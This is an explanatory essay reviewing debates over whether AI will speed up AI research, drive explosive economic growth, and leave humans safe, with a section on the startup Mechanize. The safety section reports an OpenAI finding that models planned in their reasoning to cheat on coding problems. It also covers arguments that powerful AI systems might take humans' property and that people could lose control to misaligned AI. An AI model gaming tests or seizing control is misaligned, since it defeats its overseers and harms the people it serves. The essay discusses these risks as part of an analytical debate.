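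Patel also describes a study he commissioned of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from new ways of filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expert knowledge of other fields, so automated researchers might be able to do it too. This supports Patel's case, but the study covers only pre-training. A model that has to learn how to run a project for months may need data that nobody can get by filtering the internet.

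### Whether AI research is already speeding up

In 2025 Erdil doubted reports that AI was saving researchers a lot of time, because he could not see a matching acceleration in the data. Much better evidence is now available from one company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR does not accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

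The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. A single new method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the first reasoning models in 2024, and cautioned that it might not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check.

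METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change at Anthropic, which weakens Erdil and Besiroglu's argument that software progress keeps pace with hardware. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so the finding does not show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must work to double the overall pace of AI progress through software alone. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Because models also improve through more training compute, software progress would have to more than double, perhaps speeding up two to three times. Cotra assumed that labour and experimental compute matter equally, as in the soft-limit formula, so research labour would have to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or roughly four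 to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brought the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

A threefold speed-up in software would be difficult to reconcile with the hard limit, under which extra labour can at most double research effort. But if overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, software progress needs to be only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which the hard limit allows. METR's range is too wide to distinguish between the two formulas.

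Another Anthropic figure is harder to reconcile with a tenfold gain. Patel reports that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. If people did the other 74% at their old speed, output per human hour would rise by at most 35%. For researchers to be ten times as productive, AI must also be speeding up most of the work that people still lead.

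METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) The company also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it could be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore cannot check the part of the assessment most relevant to Erdil and Besiroglu's objection. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the findings and changed his forecasts only slightly.

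### How the forecasts changed

Patel changed his mind much more. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything. But he expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and thinks that would remove most of the models' weaknesses.

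The writer Ramez Naam is not convinced that automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. On a simple reading, an improvement of 100 units would lead to another 10 to 20, then another 1 to 4, and the total would level off at 111 to 125. He also saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, makes it harder to deny that progress is accelerating at Anthropic, but a doubling of speed is still compatible with a loop that fades. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

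Erdil has moved partway towards Patel's view. In April 2025 he put the chance of an explosion at about 10% over a decade. In the November 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo, published by Patel, he gave 10–20% over the next three years for a software-only explosion that produces, for example, ten years of progress in six months, with the amount of real-world data also roughly fixed. In his introduction, Patel words the event differently, giving Erdil's odds as around 20% for an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

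The comparison is rough because the definitions differ. Spread evenly over time, 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, and 10–20% in three years is between 3% and 7% a year. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence is still too weak to justify odds that high.

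## Whether growth would be gradual and spread across the economy

Erdil and Besiroglu forecast 30% annual growth. They expect it to come from AI expanding the whole economy at once, including chips, factories, data and labour, rather than from an explosion set off by automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that growth could be very fast but thinks they underrate how much of it will come from intelligence.

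### Why new technology needs the rest of the economy

When Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, he was thinking of many changes that made one another more useful. Erdil gave the electric light as an example on Patel's podcast. Heating something until it glows is a simple idea, but Edison had to try many filaments to find one that lasted and gave enough light. He also had to build power stations and run lines to houses, because American homes around 1880 had no electricity.

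Erdil sees AI the same way. Language models learned from text people put on the internet over about thirty years, and developers could not have trained a leading model on a small fraction of it. He expects developers to collect data on other skills by deploying AI widely, much as ChatGPT sometimes asks users which of two answers they prefer.

Patel suggested that AI could build a robot version of Shenzhen, the Chinese manufacturing centre, in a desert. Its factories would build more factories, and this separate economy might grow by 10,000% a year while the rest of the world hardly changed. Erdil found this "much more plausible than a software-only singularity", because hardware would grow along with software. But chipmaking depends on suppliers all over the world, and he doubted that a single city could replace them.

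Erdil admits that the feedback loop could in principle run in much less than the whole world economy. He objects mainly to the cost, because AI developers would do better to use their existing suppliers and customers than to start again in a desert. People who expect a separate AI economy often assume that regulation would block wide use of AI. Erdil thinks they are generalising from housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where looser rules would have brought much smaller gains than they would for AI.

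Even so, he expects growth to be uneven. It might begin in a small part of the world, as it did in the Industrial Revolution, and then vary by country depending on each country's AI rules. His view is therefore closer to Patel's than the word "gradual" suggests.

### How bottlenecks fit with 30% growth

A standard formula from economics shows why it matters that everything grows together. Let *K* be capital, such as machines and buildings, and let *L* be labour, with both starting at 1. If capital receives 40% of income and labour 60%, output is roughly

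*K*^0.4 · *L*^0.6

| What doubles | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Capital only | 32% |
| Labour only | 52% |
| Both | 100% |

Erdil's figures on the podcast were a little different, about 0.3 for capital and 0.6 for labour, but the conclusion is the same. After five doublings of capital alone, the economy has 32 times as many machines but only four times the output. If labour doubles each time as well, output also rises 32-fold, and the economy can keep investing at the same rate.

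Erdil said AI-driven growth would differ from China's boom mainly because factories could keep making chips to run AI workers, while a country cannot double its human workforce every few years. China had relied on investment and new technology, he said, without a huge increase in its labour force. Mowshowitz objected that China had in effect gained labour too, by moving people out of very unproductive jobs, although a country can move each worker out of farming only once.

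Besiroglu used the price of a chip to estimate how fast the economy could grow. Nvidia's H100 cost about $30,000 and performed roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. If it could run software as good as the brain's, it might earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself in four to seven months. He concluded that the economy might double in about a year. Delays could slow growth well below that rate and still leave it at 30% a year. But he left out the cost of electricity and buildings, and assumed that AI workers would still earn human wages after their numbers had multiplied, though Erdil expects wages to fall eventually.

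The limits Erdil and Besiroglu described apply to current AI, or to a world in which reasoning improves and little else does. Their forecast of explosive growth assumes AI that can replace a worker outright, in an economy that is also building more of everything else. This difference largely answers Mowshowitz's complaint that they spent an hour on AI's limits and then forecast such growth. He came close to this reading when he wrote that there is "a lot of ruin" in a nation, meaning that an economy can have many bottlenecks and still grow quickly.

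The jobs that AI cannot yet do are a more serious problem for the forecast. Economists often point out that slow-growing sectors take up a growing share of the economy and slow overall growth. Erdil replied that anyone making this objection should say which sectors they mean, how large they are, and how badly a shortage there would limit the rest of the economy. He added that people who lose their jobs to AI could move into the work that remains. For example, a software engineer might take a physical job at a much higher wage than such jobs pay today.

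But moving workers into physical jobs helps only once. Suppose AI automates all remote work, which accounts for 46% of US wages, and that physical work is a hard limit on output. If everyone moved into physical jobs and was equally good at them, output would rise by about 85%, or a little over two years of 30% growth. For growth to continue after that, robots would have to take over physical work too. With a softer limit, growth could last longer, but AI that can do every remote job may not be enough for the decades of explosive growth some people imagine.

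Erdil thought regulation was the strongest objection to explosive growth. The world has avoided human cloning, and he did not think a 10% to 20% chance that global rules would slow AI enough to prevent explosive growth was unreasonable. He thought AI would be harder to stop than cloning because it is more valuable and matters more for national security. Mowshowitz agreed that stopping AI would be hard but not impossible.

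### Whether reasoning removes the other bottlenecks

Mowshowitz's main reply is that better reasoning would help remove the bottlenecks Besiroglu lists. As evidence that good reasoning is scarce, he points to an economic crisis of the previous month. He blames the crisis on a single failure of reasoning, and forecasters expected it to take several percentage points off GDP. He does not name it, but he almost certainly means the US tariffs of spring 2025, which he called "a giant own goal" in his interview with Labenz.

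The tariffs are an awkward example, though. In the same interview, Mowshowitz discussed o3's answer about their effect on Knoxville, Tennessee. He thought it was correct and unsurprising, the sort of briefing an intern could write for a member of Congress. Good reasoning about tariffs was therefore easy to find, and the government went ahead anyway. The economist Tyler Cowen has made a similar point about clean water in sub-Saharan Africa, which many people lack even though the knowledge needed to provide it is not scarce.

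Mowshowitz does not think politics would stop a superintelligence. He told Labenz that a superintelligence could easily have won the 2024 US presidential election for Kamala Harris by running an ordinary, competent campaign. If he is right, a superintelligence could give good advice and get people to act on it. But he was talking about AI far more capable than o3, and he supported his claim with examples of unusually persuasive people.

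Mowshowitz also overstated Besiroglu's view when he described it as saying that a lack of good reasoning "is not a bottleneck on the economy". Besiroglu had called intelligence "kind of important" and denied that the world is "totally bottlenecked" by a shortage of good reasoning. But he added that this shortage was not really what kept the world from growing much faster, and later in the episode he said that "intelligence isn't the bottleneck". So he saw reasoning as a minor constraint compared with others, which Mowshowitz would still reject. Erdil agreed with Patel that a million people like the mathematician John von Neumann would do far more for growth than a million ordinary people.

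The remaining disagreement is over how much extra intelligence could achieve before factories, data and customers catch up. Besiroglu traced it to the general question of how much anyone can work out by thinking alone. Erdil cited British planners before the Second World War, who expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties in the first few weeks. By his account, Britain had fewer in the entire war. Daytime bombers were easy to shoot down, night bombing was inaccurate, and firefighters saved many buildings. The planners lacked the experience they needed, although a better analyst might have foreseen some of these problems.

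### Output and GDP in 2026

Recent evidence suggests that bottlenecks matter a good deal for current AI. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Besides writing the code, someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. Besiroglu made roughly the same point about new technology in general.

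AI's effect on the whole economy is also small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money spent on data centres went on imports. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

Both results fit Erdil and Besiroglu's account, but neither shows what more capable AI would do. The coding study measured tools that help people with part of a job, while the growth forecast depends on AI that can do the whole job. On the podcast, Erdil said that firms have to reorganise their work to benefit from current AI, whereas they could take on a true AI worker much as they would a new employee, who may need at most six months to become productive. Furman's estimate is mainly about the cost of building data centres,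 so it provides little evidence about what future models will produce in them. Mowshowitz could accept both findings and still expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks.

### Whether people would be safe

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI systems to end up doing most of the world's work and receiving most of its income. Wages would rise at first, because people would do the parts of their jobs that AI could not. Later, competition from AI would push wages down. Erdil thinks that by then people would own enormous amounts of capital, and that even those who owned none would be better off than they are today.

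A small share of a very large economy could make people rich. If output grew by 30% a year, it would be a hundred times larger in under 18 years. People as a group could then receive only 1% of it and still have as much as they do now. If they kept that 1%, further growth would make them richer.

Erdil gave two reasons why AI systems might let humans keep their last small share. The AI systems would gain little by taking it, and doing so would damage the rules that let them trade with one another. He pointed out that the United States could easily invade Guatemala but does not. Patel answered with the example of the East India Company, which began by trading in India and ended by ruling much of it. Besiroglu argued that war is wasteful, so the two sides would have reason to negotiate. Patel replied that people might then peacefully accept very poor terms because they knew they would lose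 a fight.

Mowshowitz asked why AI systems that controlled nearly everything would not take the rest. He wrote that property rights have never been secure over the long term and would be even less secure for people who could not defend them. He expects people's capital to be taken or to dwindle. He also asked why AI systems would preserve the public goods that people need to survive. This danger is separate because AI systems could leave people's wealth untouched and still ruin the air or the climate.

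One possible answer to the first objection is that an AI system may hesitate to rob people for fear of being robbed next. Filan (2026) discusses this idea with Assadi in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, along with the case of the British settlers and the Tasmanians. This fear should be strongest in systems that expect newer models to overtake them. It protects people less from a system that expects to stay in charge, and it doesn't protect them from the loss of public goods.

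Erdil relied most on how current AIs behave. "Just look at the AIs we have today," he said. "Can you imagine them doing that?" When Patel granted that there was some evidence "that they're good boys", Erdil said there was "more than some evidence". Patel then mentioned an OpenAI paper in which models planned, in their written reasoning, to cheat on coding problems. Erdil compared them to students who find the answer key on the back of a test.

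This was the part of the podcast that shocked Mowshowitz most. He asked whether Erdil had seen how o3 behaves, but gave no examples in the post. Labenz noted that, according to OpenAI, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor. That is a real fault, but it is very different from seizing power. Good behaviour by current models is also limited evidence of how AI would behave if it controlled most of the economy, because people can still correct these models or switch them off.

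Erdil was still arguing about this in November 2026, with Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. Patel reports that they agreed on more than he had expected, including the need for a plan. But they disagreed over how AI systems far more numerous and capable than humans would treat humanity, and over how much it matters that current models mostly seem "pretty nice". They also discussed whether superintelligence would be more like descendants or invaders. Kokotajlo thinks that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years.

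### The case for and against Mechanize

Mechanize's founders want to automate work quickly because they think the benefits will be immense. On the podcast, Besiroglu estimated that a year's delay might cost consumers tens of trillions of dollars. Erdil said 100 million or more people might also die because new cures from AI would come too late. That estimate is too high for the present, since only about 60 million people die each year from all causes, though that number will rise as the world's population ages.

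The argument also assumes that going faster does not make disaster more likely. Even Erdil's figure of 100 million lives is only 1.25% of a world population of eight billion. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 70%, as Mowshowitz does, that is a modest reduction to expect from a year of extra preparation. Erdil doubts that a pause would help at all, because he thinks safety researchers need larger models to learn from. He said that researchers who had stopped at the computing budgets of 2016 would have discovered almost nothing useful.

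Six months later, the founders made a broader argument in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compared humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They noted that inventors often make the same discovery independently, as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult did in 1886 when they found the same way to smelt aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic. They also argued that governments can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one that offers an overwhelming advantage. They concluded that full automation is inevitable and that the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

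This argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay, which Barnett and colleagues concede is possible. Developers might also be able to choose which kinds of AI come first, even if all of them come eventually. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, makes this case against the founders' essay in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can deliberately advance some technologies ahead of others.

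Mowshowitz's verdict on Mechanize in April 2025 depended on when superintelligence would arrive. If it is far off, he wrote, speeding up practical automation could make sense, because people would get useful help with everyday work. If it is near, he thought the company's work would bring it even closer, leaving less time to prepare and making a good outcome less likely. In that case, Mechanize would be worthwhile only if it advanced everyday automation without also advancing superintelligence, which he thought would take very careful work.

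Mechanize's plans make that separation difficult. The skills it wants to teach AI, such as carrying out long, vague tasks, are useful in AI research as well as in offices. Mowshowitz told Labenz that the founders might accidentally solve OpenAI's problems in automating its own research. He compared their move from Epoch to leaving a job saving the world to open a cupcake shop. He said he likes cupcakes, but that they had been doing something better. He would be sceptical but willing to listen, he added, if Mechanize came to him for investment advice.
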